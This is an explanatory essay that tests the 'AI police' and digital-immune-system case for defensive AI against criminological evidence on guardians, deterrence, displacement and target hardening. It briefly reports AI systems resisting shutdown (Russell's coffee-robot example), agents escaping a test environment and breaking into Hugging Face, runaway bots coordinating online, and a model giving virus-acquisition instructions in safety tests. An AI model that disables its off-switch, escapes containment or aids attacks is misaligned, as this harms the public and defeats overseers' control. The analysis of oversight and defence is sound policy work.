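# Can defensive AI systems guard against misaligned or misused AI?

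## The policing analogy and what a guardian does

Defensive AI is the use of AI systems to prevent harm from other AI systems. The harm may start with a person, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, or with an AI system that pursues aims nobody meant it to have. Some researchers and companies argue that defensive AI can go beyond better security tools, and that trustworthy AI systems can keep harmful ones in check generally, much as police forces contain crime without abolishing it. If good systems can reliably stop bad ones, the world can tolerate many people building powerful AI, even if some are careless or malicious. If not, someone has to prevent harmful systems from being built at all, which is harder and more intrusive.

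Criminologists use the word "guardian" for a person whose presence or action prevents a harmful act. Here the guardian is usually an AI system. The offender is the person using AI, or the AI system acting on its own, that carries out the harmful act. The word "offender" does not imply moral guilt.

### Police for machines

The best-known version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In September 2019 LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American which held that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. An argument with other researchers followed on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text.

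Stuart Russell, a critic of the way researchers give AI systems fixed objectives, proposed a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for getting coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun answered that sensible builders would write safeguards into the robot's objective and keep a way to add more. If those failed, he said, there were other defences, including a second machine built only to neutralise the first. He argued that this second machine "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones.

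Zador added that people might build "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, to make attacking humans risky. Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and was acting as a kind of moderator, took the worry to be that armed guards can be misaligned too. LeCun objected to Bengio's use of the word "military" for the guards. He said defensive systems would be "akin to the police, to law enforcement", with a "jurisdiction" that covered AI systems but never humans. He admitted that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they had no design for an autonomous machine, and he left open whether a state or a company would command this police force.

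The police were a backstop in 2019. By 2024 they had moved closer to the centre of LeCun's case, and the terms had shifted. LeCun told TIME that January that badly behaved systems would meet "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police or armies do. The armies were back, and the guardian now had to be smarter, where in 2019 similar computing power and a narrow purpose had been enough. In March, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the phrase was "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". (A rogue AI is a misaligned system operating outside human control.)

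LeCun argued on the podcast that the good side would have the smarter machines because AI advances gradually and discoveries spread fast, so nobody gets far ahead. He said other groups reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, within three months. Bad people would exist, he argued, but would not have better technology than good people. He still thinks progress is gradual. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reported him telling an audience in Seoul that progress comes step by step across many fields, so no AI with superpowers can suddenly appear and rule humanity.

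The premise about specialised machines looks weaker. LeCun had long pointed to narrow systems with superhuman skill, and in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he notes that a $30 toy will beat its owner at chess. But chess is a closed game in which both sides know the legal moves. A machine meant to stop a general-purpose offender has to cope with whatever that offender tries, such as hacking, persuasion or fraud, so its job is not narrow. Later critics, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, have doubted that a good system could stop a more capable bad one.

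### The immune system and the security industry

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, revived the idea with a biological analogy in place of policing, calling on the United States to build a "digital immune system". American policy had relied on denying advanced chips to rivals and asking developers to put guardrails on their models. Nouri thought both measures left too many gaps for a technology that is easy to copy and repurpose, and proposed adding defensive AI as a third. Such models learn what normal activity looks like, along with known patterns of attack, then flag deviations and contain them, if necessary before any human notices.

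Banks already use models of this kind to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use them against phishing. Nouri wanted to use them on power grids too, where a model trained on ordinary readings could spot odd voltage flows at a substation before equipment is damaged. Another model, inside a DNA synthesis machine, would compare each order with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found a match. Nouri proposed a third use against disinformation, but conceded that current detection tools are not keeping up. Nouri also called for federal research money, common standards and testing, help for small utilities and schools, and protection of the defensive models against tampering.

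A police force works partly by deterring offenders, whereas an immune system recognises pathogens and destroys them. It therefore works equally well on an invader that cannot be deterred. This means Nouri's proposal depends less on the offender's psychology than Zador's protector robots did, and more on detection.

By September 2026 the security industry had largely adopted this view. Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in *The future is AI vs. AI* that executives and researchers saw more AI as the surest answer to a growing security crisis. Researchers were by then investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, while the public had known of dozens. The chipmaker Nvidia had just announced an open-source platform, developed with more than 100 other companies, for monitoring and possibly quarantining AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other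 systems). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered conditional reassurance, saying, "If it's not an engineering problem, it's not solvable," and adding that companies would not keep advancing if they thought the problem was beyond them. This is evidence of the companies' confidence, but it does little to show that they can solve the problem.

### What a capable guardian has to do

Criminology describes a guardian's work more fully and exactly than LeCun's image of police or Nouri's image of an immune system. In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a crime needs three things at one place and time: a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. The theory emphasizes circumstances more than the offender's character, and some writers on AI have shifted their emphasis in the same way. *When AIs Become Unruly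 Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough, because safety will depend on the world that agents share.

Criminologists later added two roles alongside the guardian: handlers, who control potential offenders, and managers, who control places. These roles apply fairly well to AI. A developer that monitors its own model is a handler, a cloud company that monitors what runs on its servers is a manager, and a defensive system on a hospital's network is a guardian in the strict sense. LeCun's AI police would presumably do all three jobs. The personal AI assistant he also described on the podcast, which would screen out manipulative messages like a spam filter, would be only a guardian, because it would protect its owner without stopping the offender from targeting someone else.

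*Guardianship for crime prevention* (2011), a review of the research, found that evaluations support the idea that guardians help prevent crime, but that high-quality field tests were "wholly lacking". Most of the support seems to come from correlations, such as higher burglary rates where homes stand empty. This makes the theory reasonable to use as a checklist, but a poor basis for predicting how much harm a given guardian will prevent.

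A person's presence alone is a weak measure of guardianship. For *Guardians on Guardianship*, Reynald (2010) interviewed 255 residents of 13 neighbourhoods in and around The Hague, all at home or close by in the daytime, about what they noticed on their street and what they did about it. The answers pointed to three dimensions of a capable guardian: willingness to supervise, ability to detect potential offenders, and willingness to intervene. Thirty-eight residents (15 percent) paid no attention to the street. Of the 217 who did, 9 percent said they would ignore something suspicious, 11 percent would keep watching without intervening, and 80 percent would act, though about half of those would only call the police or another authority. Overall, about two thirds of the 255 residents would watch and then act, and only a third would step in themselves. These are people's own accounts of what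 they would do, so the true figures may be lower.

#### Willingness to supervise

Whether an AI guardian passes this test depends on the people who have to install it, pay for its computing and let it read their records, although the software itself does not get bored or distracted. An industry analyst whom Bomey and Sabin quote pointed out that security agents running beside ordinary agents add to the computing workload, and some security teams are already overwhelmed by decisions about what to buy. Reynald found that the share of residents unwilling to supervise was twice as high in high-crime neighbourhoods as in low-crime ones. Organisations could easily show a similar pattern, with the weakest guardians in the places that offenders find most inviting, as Nouri's concern for small utilities and school systems suggests.

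#### Ability to detect

The Dutch residents mostly judged by behaviour that did not fit the street, such as aggression, attempts to hide, hanging about without purpose and peering into cars. One said that only someone who had lived there for years would know what to look for. Nouri's models also learn what is normal in order to detect what is not. This is difficult with AI agents because nobody has watched them for long. They are new, their tasks vary, and an agent that solves a problem in an unexpected way may just be good at its job. An executive in Bomey and Sabin's account compared the task to stopping a teenager from sneaking out at night. A parent can forbid the doors, the garage and the windows, but would not think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall.

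In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, somewhat like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real examples from fakes produced by a second component. Bengio replied that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed one does not work. He was talking about training, but a guardian that stays the same while offenders adapt to it could run into similar trouble.

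#### Willingness to intervene

For a machine, this depends on training, permissions and law. A guardian might cut off an agent's network access, or it might only raise an alarm. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) described a hotline that encourages AI agents to report one another, the equivalent of phoning the police. Reynald notes that indirect intervention of this kind tends to bring a slower response. A guardian's own safeguards can also hinder it. When agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the guardrails on American models hampered the platform's investigation, and it turned to a Chinese model. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the owners of a defensive AI have to obey the law and are liable if the AI breaks it, so LeCun's good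 AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one.

The research in The Hague also found that many residents would shout at someone stealing small goods but would call the police about a break-in. They could be modest guardians because they had a stronger one to call. In LeCun's argument, the AI police are supposed to be that stronger guardian, so they may have nobody to call if they meet an offender they cannot handle.

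### Misuse, misalignment and the single catastrophe

LeCun told TIME that an AI might behave badly "either by bad design or deliberately", and gave the same remedy for both. The two cases differ in ways that affect a guardian's chances of success. Misused AI does harm because a person directs it to. That person has a bank account and a location, and usually wants to avoid prison, so the law can punish or deter them. Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, so there may be no such person for the law to act against. It may also run on the same model as its guardian and share the guardian's flaws.

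In 2019 LeCun and Zador treated weaponised AI as a real danger and accidental takeover as a fantasy. Bengio thought they had passed over the first too quickly. Even if engineers solved alignment, he asked, what would stop one greedy or foolish person from unleashing a dangerous system? Their dismissal of accidental takeover has since become harder to defend. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) described researchers' alarm at runaway bots that had reached the internet and in at least one case coordinated there. According to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun remained unconcerned and thought the agents in the Hugging Face incident did exactly what their operators had asked, inside sandboxes (sealed test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right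 about the sandboxes. But an intrusion needs the same response whoever is to blame, so blame matters little to a guardian during an attack and much more beforehand, when somebody has to decide whether threats of punishment are worth making.

How reliable guardians need to be also depends on how much harm a single successful attempt would do, whether the threat is misuse or misalignment. Police forces succeed while tolerating a lot of crime. Suppose guardians stop 99 percent of attempts at card fraud. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed, banks refund the victims, and investigators learn something for next time. Most people would call that excellent policing. Now suppose that a single success would kill millions of people. If guardians stop each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With *p* at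 99 percent and 100 attempts, that chance is about 63 percent, so the same skill that worked well against fraud would fail here. Raising *p* to 99.9 percent lowers the chance to about 10 percent, but after 1,000 attempts it is back to about 63 percent.

LeCun would reply that engineers learn from failure. Early jetliners lost wings, and jet engines took decades of refinement to become as reliable as they are. On the podcast he called it "ridiculous" to think that getting AI slightly wrong would mean death. Aviation did become safe this way, and gradual progress in AI does make it likelier that small accidents will come before large ones. But the aviation industry survived every crash and could study it. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Bengio argued that the harm from mistakes stayed limited and local while the agents making them were weak humans. As agents gain power, even gradually,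 one mistake can threaten a whole society and leave little time to react.

### The offense-defense balance

Whether guardians can keep up also depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. If an attacker needs $10,000 worth of AI computing to find and exploit a flaw in a water utility's control software, and the utility can find and fix the same flaw for $2,000, the balance between them favours defence by five to one.

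Now suppose there are 1,000 utilities, each running different software, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt one of them, no matter which. The attacker still spends $10,000, but the defenders have to protect every utility at $2,000 each, for a total of $2 million. Defence now costs 200 times as much as attack, although nobody's skill has changed. If all the utilities run the same software, the defenders can develop a single fix for $2,000 and install it at each site for $50. Their total falls to $52,000, which is still about five times what the attacker spends.

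Defenders can afford to spend more than attackers if they are rich enough. At a ratio of 200 to one they need 200 times the attacker's budget, which a country facing a few criminals may well have. LeCun makes a much stronger claim when he says that a defensive machine wins with "similar" computing resources, since this amounts to saying that defence costs no more than attack. When TIME's interviewer asked what would happen if attack were easier, LeCun cited a RAND Corporation study that found the models of the day gave no real help with bioweapons, then said that the good side should stay ahead by progressing faster. But the study was about weak models, and by August 2025 Nouri was reporting that Anthropic's Opus 4 had, in safety tests, produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses and carried out an unassisted intrusion across several computers. Even a defender who stays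 ahead with a better model can still lose if each attack costs a fraction of the defence against it.

### What the analogy takes for granted

Policing works as well as it does because of several familiar facts about ordinary criminals that rarely need stating. People who argue for AI guardians mostly assume, without saying so, that the same facts hold for misaligned or misused AI.

1. Offenders are few. Most people obey most laws most of the time, and a modest number of officers can attend to the rest. Software copies itself cheaply, and one person with enough computing power can run thousands of agents.

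2. Offenders are weaker than the police collectively. A burglar may outrun one officer but not a whole force. LeCun relies on this when he says that bad people will not have superior technology. It could fail if a leading developer's own most capable system were the offender.

3. Guardians can identify offenders. Human offenders have faces and fingerprints, and neighbours who know whether they belong on the street. An agent can run under a stolen account and look much like the harmless agents around it.

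4. Offenders fear the consequences. Criminologists call the effect deterrence: preventing an act by making the offender expect that it will not pay. Zador's protector robots depend on it. LeCun leans on it less, having argued that engineers can alter a machine's objectives directly, whereas laws can only threaten humans. That works for machines still in their engineers' hands.

5. No offender can do irreparable harm in one act. Even a terrible murder leaves the police, the courts and the city standing, and they can catch the murderer afterwards.

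Some of these assumptions matter more than others. A police force can work without offenders fearing it if it can catch them or lock the doors, as Nouri's immune system is meant to do. It can also cope with many offenders if each is weak. But if the harm is irreparable, a guardian has to stop every attempt before it is complete, because a later arrest can't undo the harm.

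## How policing prevents crime: the evidence on deterrence

The most useful thing police can do about crime is keep people from attempting it. Deterrence costs little because nobody then has to chase, try or imprison anyone. Research on human offenders shows that a higher chance of capture deters crime well, but adding years to an already long sentence has very little effect.

### The offender's bet

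Economists treat the decision to offend as a bet. Gary Becker published the first full theory of this kind in 1968, and a simple version goes as follows. A crime would bring the offender a gain *G*. With probability *p* the police catch the offender, who then loses the gain and suffers a penalty that he or she would have paid *S* to avoid. With probability 1 − *p* the offender gets away with it. A rational offender who is neutral about risk acts when

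(1 − *p*)*G* > *pS*

Suppose a thief can make $1,000 from a stolen car, the chance of capture is 20 percent, and the thief would pay $1,800 to avoid the punishment. A captured thief doesn't keep the car, so the expected gain is $800. The expected penalty is $360, so stealing the car is worth $440 on average. If the legislature doubles the penalty, the expected penalty rises to $720, which is still less than $800, so the thief steals the car. If the police double the chance of capture instead, the expected penalty is again $720, but the expected gain falls to $600. The theft now loses $120 on average, so the thief doesn't steal the car.

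Doubling *p* therefore hurts the offender more than doubling *S*, and the difference is always *pG*, here $200. This difference matters most when the haul is large and the penalty is light. If offenders kept their gains after capture, the difference would disappear, and certainty would matter more than severity only to offenders who enjoy risk. *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences* lists the loss of illegal gains among several reasons why offenders may respond more to certainty than to severity even if they don't enjoy risk.

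The same formula gives the chance of capture a guardian must reach to deter an offender. The offender acts whenever *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *S*), which is about 36 percent for the car thief, so police can deter this thief without catching most thieves. But the threshold rises as the prize grows. Someone who valued success a hundred times as much as they feared the penalty would act at any chance of capture below 99 percent.

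### Certainty and severity

In the example, doubling the penalty has almost two thirds the effect of doubling the chance of capture. Real penalties seem to be much less effective than that. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

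The cleanest tests of whether harsher penalties deter crime compare people who face different penalties for the same act. In Florida, an offender who turns 18 moves from the juvenile courts to the adult ones, where sentences are much longer. If longer sentences deter, offending should drop around the eighteenth birthday. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for this drop in individual criminal histories. Nagin reports in *Deterrence*, which restates the conclusions of his 2013 review, that they found a very small change, nowhere near statistical significance. Ignorance of the law does not fully explain this result. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young American men estimated their chance of jail for car theft as 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood, but she found no convincing sign that they offended less.

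Nagin also cites two studies of adults. Richmond, Virginia, sent felons who committed gun crimes to the federal courts, where sentences were far longer, but the threat had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law had more effect. People with two qualifying convictions, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one. But the imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, reviewed prison research and concluded that the better studies of how much the prospect of prison deters crime at current levels of punishment "mostly said: not much".

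Impatience is one explanation. The abstract of *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, an earlier version of the Florida study, describes potential offenders as "extremely impatient, myopic, or both". If someone finds each further year of prison only 70 percent as bad to contemplate as the year before it, a ten-year sentence seems only 17 percent worse to them than a five-year one, so the state pays for twice as much prison but adds very little to *S*.

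Another explanation is that much of the penalty comes with the arrest. Friends and family find out, and an employer may too, whatever the court later decides. Nagin therefore refined the old principle that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. His version refers to the certainty of apprehension, because nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of being caught. Punishment also depends on the chances of being charged and convicted. If police catch 20 percent of thieves, prosecutors charge half of those, and courts convict 80 percent of the people charged, only 8 percent of thieves are convicted.

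*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work that the US National Institute of Justice wrote for policymakers, puts this more strongly. It calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". This is a fair reading of the evidence on long sentences, but punishment still matters, because certainty deters people only if they expect something unpleasant to follow. If *S* is zero in the formula, the offender acts at any *p* below 1. Nagin describes a randomised trial by David Weisburd and colleagues in which people who owed court-ordered fines paid them when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. Weisburd and colleagues called this "the miracle of the cells".

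Deterrence also depends on the offender's own estimate of *p*, which can be far from the true figure. A hidden detector may catch many offenders, but it deters nobody until they learn or suspect that it exists. This is a problem for designers of AI guardians, who may want to keep their methods secret so that offenders cannot work around them.

### Police on the street

It is hard to show that police presence reduces crime, because places with a lot of crime hire a lot of police. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a 1988 survey in which 18 of 22 papers found either more crime where there were more police or no relationship. We can learn little from such results about what would happen if a city hired another hundred officers.

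In 1972 and 1973 the police department of Kansas City, Missouri, ran an experiment to test whether routine patrols prevent crime. Working with the Police Foundation, a research body, it divided 15 patrol beats into three groups of five. One group had no routine patrols, and police cars entered only to answer calls. Another had two to three times the usual number of patrols, and the third kept the usual number. After a year, George Kelling and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in crime, residents' fear of crime or their satisfaction with the police.

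The experiment was too weak to show that patrol is useless, though many people took it as proof. It covered only fifteen beats, and cars answering calls were still visible in the beats without patrols. A couple of extra cars spread over a large area may also go unnoticed. The result is better evidence against thin, random patrol than against police presence in general.

Removing the police altogether has a clearer effect. Denmark lost its whole police force in September 1944, when the German occupiers rounded up its officers. According to the account Nagin cites, robbery and other street crimes immediately rose sharply, while fraud changed much less. Visible guardians seem to matter most for crimes that happen in view of them. Their mere presence may therefore not deter AI misuse well, since using AI to write phishing messages is more like fraud than street robbery.

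The best-known modern study, by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, examined the police response to a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires. On July 18, 1994, a bomb destroyed the city's main Jewish centre, killing 85 people. A week later the government put a 24-hour police guard on every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country. It chose those places because of terrorism, not ordinary crime, so the study could avoid the problem that crime attracts police. Di Tella and Schargrodsky collected records of car thefts from April to December on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods. Thirty-seven of the blocks contained a protected institution.

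Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared the change in thefts on guarded blocks with the change on blocks more than two blocks away. The guards reduced thefts by 0.081 per block per month, which is 75 percent of the 0.108 average on the distant blocks. Thefts on blocks one or two away from a guard were no lower than on the distant blocks, except that adjacent blocks had fewer thefts in August. The researchers suspected that this exception arose because thieves needed a few weeks to learn that the guards could not leave their posts.

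Guarding one block around the clock cost about $3,428 a month in wages. Each guarded block had 0.081 fewer car thefts a month, and the average stolen car was worth $8,403, so the guard saved about $680 worth of cars a month, a fifth of the cost. The government was paying to prevent bombings, but few cities could afford to put an officer on every block at that price. This is why cheap software guardians, which can at least be deployed everywhere, appeal to people who think about the same problem on computer networks.

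A serious objection to the 75 percent figure is that a thief who sees a police officer can walk a few blocks and steal a different car. Criminologists call this displacement, which means that crime moves to other places, targets or methods when someone guards one of them. If it happened in Buenos Aires, thefts rose on the blocks that Di Tella and Schargrodsky used for comparison, which would make the police look more effective than they were.

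Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, reanalyzed the same data. They separated unguarded blocks within three blocks of a protected building from those farther away, and matched guarded, near and far blocks that had identical records of theft before the attack. Thefts rose on the near blocks by about 0.06 per block per month, while guarded and far blocks were statistically indistinguishable. We would expect this pattern if the guards had displaced crime without reducing it. But it could also have arisen because officers were transferred from ordinary duties, or because parking bans outside protected buildings pushed cars onto nearby streets.

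Donohue and colleagues call their own evidence limited. The matching left only 21 guarded blocks. Outside one neighbourhood, most matched blocks had no car thefts before the attack, and guards cannot reduce thefts below zero. The reanalysis therefore does not show that the guards failed to deter anyone, but it suggests that 75 percent is an upper estimate of their benefit to the city as a whole, even if it is about right for people who parked beside them.

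### Hot spots and displacement

Crime is heavily concentrated, so police can reduce crimes such as car theft more efficiently by going where they are common than by guarding blocks because they contain a synagogue. Lawrence Sherman and colleagues found that 3 percent of addresses and intersections in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. In Seattle, between 4 and 5 percent of street segments accounted for half of all crime incidents in each of 14 years.

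In the first randomised trial of hot-spot policing, also in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd had the police roughly double patrols at some of these places but not others. Total calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent relative to the hot spots without extra patrols. Unlike in Kansas City, the extra officers were in small places where offenders would see them.

The Campbell review of hot-spot policing pools 78 tests from 65 studies, 27 of them randomised. Sixty-two of the tests reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised studies, though it remained statistically significant. Braga and Weisburd (2020) see little disagreement that hot-spot policing works, but they think the size of the effect raises important questions for policy. A police chief might reasonably be delighted with a 10% reduction, but it would be little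 comfort to someone relying on a guardian to stop every attempt.

Displacement is less of a problem than the Buenos Aires dispute suggests. A committee of the US National Research Council, quoted by Braga and Weisburd, concluded that hot-spot policing reduces crime "without simply displacing crime", and that nearby areas often improve too, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The review *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* also describes displacement as rarely total.

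Offenders don't simply move elsewhere, probably in part because one place is a poor substitute for another. A dealer's customers know which corner to visit, and a burglar knows some streets better than others. Car thieves in Buenos Aires had more choice. Donohue and colleagues note that thieves had struck on or beside 51 percent of the blocks in the months before the attack, so an unguarded car was never far away. An attacker scanning the internet for vulnerable computers is more like these thieves than like the dealer. The encouraging findings on displacement come from studies of physical places, and it is doubtful that they extend to networks where every target is equally near.

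These studies mostly measure visible presence. Nagin distinguishes between police acting as sentinels, whose presence stops a crime from starting, and as apprehension agents, who catch the offender afterwards. He thinks police deter mainly as sentinels. There is less evidence that catching more offenders deters others, partly because research on rapid response to calls found that it did not increase the number caught. A guardian who is never on the scene would therefore need some other way to make capture likely.

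### A higher chance of identification

Denmark greatly widened its national DNA database in May 2005, which provided a test of this. Anker, Doleac and Landersø studied the reform in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*. Police had previously added suspects only in the gravest cases, and only when the profile was essential to an investigation. After the reform, they could add anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of 18 months or more. Among the men in the study, the share of charges that led to registration rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October.

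The sample consisted of 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30. Men charged shortly before and shortly after the reform were similar, including in their predicted rates of reoffending, so the date of the charge worked rather like a lottery for entry into the database. Anker and colleagues left out the summer of 2005, when police were short-staffed and slow to apply the new rules. They estimate that registration made a man 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent, less likely to be convicted of another crime committed within a year. The effect lasted at least three years.

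A DNA database can both reduce crime and help police solve more of it. If registered men committed fewer crimes but police solved a larger share of them, convictions would understate the fall in crime. Anker and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at how soon after a crime police charged someone. DNA results usually took up to four weeks, so charges within three weeks almost certainly came from other evidence, such as a witness or an arrest at the scene. A drop in those fast charges had to come from deterrence. Burglars wearing gloves also couldn't explain the drop, because fast charges did not depend on DNA.

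Registration raised the chance that police identified the offender by 3 to 4 percentage points. Anker and colleagues combine this with the fall in crime to estimate that a 1 percent increase in the chance of detection reduces crime by 2.7 percent over three years (an elasticity of −2.7). At that rate, registered men would commit about a quarter fewer crimes if police went from solving 30 percent of crimes to solving 33 percent. Most studies find that crime responds far less to police numbers, as one would expect if hiring 1 percent more officers raises the chance of detection by less than 1 percent.

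This is probably the most encouraging of the policing studies for deterring the misuse of AI. The reform changed people's behaviour by making them easier to identify, without adding officers or lengthening sentences. Better tools for tracing an attack to the person behind it might have the same effect. But the Danish men knew that the police had their DNA, which they could not change, whereas an attacker can replace an online account much more easily.

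### Prison and immobilisers

Incapacitation, unlike deterrence, doesn't depend on fear. It prevents further crimes by removing the offender's ability to commit them, usually through imprisonment. Arrests in Buenos Aires should have reduced car theft across all the blocks in the study, because an imprisoned thief can't steal on any of them. Di Tella and Schargrodsky therefore attribute the difference in car theft between guarded and unguarded blocks to deterrence.

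Prison is a limited way to prevent crime because it usually comes after at least one crime has succeeded, which is too late if the first is a catastrophe. Long sentences also hold people past the age at which most of them would have stopped offending anyway. Nagin cites American figures showing that released prisoners aged 40 or over had a three-year rearrest rate for violent crime 56 percent lower than those aged 24 or under. Being imprisoned also doesn't seem to deter people from offending again. Compared with punishments such as probation, it leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly higher.

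Target hardening means making a target more difficult to attack, whoever the attacker is. For example, an electronic engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it detects a coded signal from the key. This lowers the chance that a theft succeeds, without changing the thief's chance of capture or the penalty. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the thief's expected gain in the earlier example drops from $800 to $80, well below the expected penalty of $360. A thief who compares the two will leave the car alone, and nine in ten attempts by thieves who don't will still fail.

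The European Union required immobilisers in new cars from 1998. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared thefts of Dutch cars built before and after the rule and found that it greatly reduced theft, even after allowing for thieves who switched to older models. The United States had no such requirement, and Hyundai and Kia left immobilisers out of many of the cars they sold there. Videos explaining how to steal these cars spread on social media, and thefts surged. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found that theft claims were nearly twice as common for Hyundai and Kia vehicles from the 2015 to 2019 model years as for other makes, even though the same police forces and penalties applied to both.

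Graham Farrell and colleagues have made a much bigger claim, known as the security hypothesis. They argue that more and better security was a main cause of the fall in crime across most rich countries from the 1990s. Car theft is their strongest case. Joyriding, which mostly attracts amateurs, fell further than theft by professionals, who are better at defeating security devices. They also suggest that securing cars prevented other kinds of crime, because car theft is often an early step in a criminal career and stolen cars help people commit other offences.

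The hypothesis is weakest at that last step. Homicide and other violence also fell, and locks do not obviously explain why people stopped assaulting each other. Immobilisers may have cut violence by keeping teenagers out of criminal careers, but this is hard to test. The timing is also a problem, because crime in the United States began falling in the early 1990s, when few American cars had immobilisers. Supporters can point to other devices, such as alarms and central locking, but the hypothesis becomes difficult to refute if any device in any country can count in its favour. Rival explanations include larger police forces, more imprisonment, ageing populations and less lead in petrol. Some offending may also have moved to online fraud, which older crime statistics counted badly.

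Better security cut car theft, whether or not it explains the fall in murder, so doubts about the security hypothesis do not much affect the case for immobilisers. Immobilisers are the more useful precedent for AI guardians because they work equally well on thieves who are patient, reckless or indifferent to prison. Presumably they would also work on an offender that was not a person. But someone has to fit one to every car, and thieves look for cars that don't have one.

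### Frequent crimes and people with something to lose

All of these results depend on crimes that happen often. The Buenos Aires study covered 794 car thefts, and the Danish one covered tens of thousands of charges. With numbers like these, researchers can detect a reduction of 10 or 40 percent, and such a reduction is worth having because each crime does limited harm. They cannot measure in the same way how much a guardian reduces the chance of an event that might happen once in a generation. Even a perfect estimate of the effect on car theft would not show the effect on such events, because people who attempt rare, enormous crimes differ from typical car thieves.

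The *S* in the formula is large only for people with something to lose, and the offenders in these studies valued their freedom, or at least an ordinary life. In Denmark, registration had larger effects on first-time offenders and on men with children. Younger men became more likely to enrol in education and older ones more likely to have a job. Anker and colleagues take this as a sign that staying out of trouble improved the course of their lives. The results also suggest that the threat of identification worked because these men had families, prospects and reputations to protect.

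The bombing that led to the Buenos Aires study happened even though the Jewish centre already had some protection, prompted by the bombing that destroyed the Israeli embassy in the same city two years earlier. Di Tella and Schargrodsky describe the police attention after the embassy attack as limited and declining. But according to a news report cited by Donohue and colleagues, a police car was permanently stationed outside the centre. The explosion destroyed the car and killed two police officers.

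## Which human attackers and AI systems can be deterred

A threat can deter offenders only if they can be identified, believe the threat, have something to lose, and care enough about the future for a later loss to outweigh an immediate gain. The Danish men in the DNA database mostly met these conditions, but many people who attack computers do not. For an AI system, it is hard even to say what "something to lose" would mean.

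### Petty cybercriminals

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks by subscription, often for a few dollars a month, to customers such as teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Many of these customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal, so they expect no punishment. If they knew it was illegal, they ought to be easy to deter, since most presumably worry about how their parents would react and about their own future prospects.

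In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and American and British police arrested seven people. The FBI seized another 13 addresses in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects using visits to the seized sites, tens of millions of attack records, and messages from hackers' forums and chat channels. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, so they had no obvious reason to play down its results.

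Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, about half of them within a day. All of those seized in May came back, typically within two days. Some operators seem to plan for seizures. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of an earlier FBI operation against 15 booters, found that one had registered a spare address six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, the new address was among the million most popular sites on the web.

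The December seizures cut DDoS attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but the volume recovered within about six weeks. That drop may overstate the seizures' effect, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. The May seizures had no clear effect. Two booters responsible for over half of all the attacks that booters reported survived both rounds. The police had removed many sellers, but demand remained, and new small services made up the lost volume.

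The threat did deter some people. Twenty-three of the booters seized in December never returned. The day after the seizures, one operator called the income risky and unsustainable, and another later put a booter's source code up for sale. Vu and colleagues also found more fear of arrest on a large hacking forum than five years earlier, when users had mostly mocked the police as unskilled.

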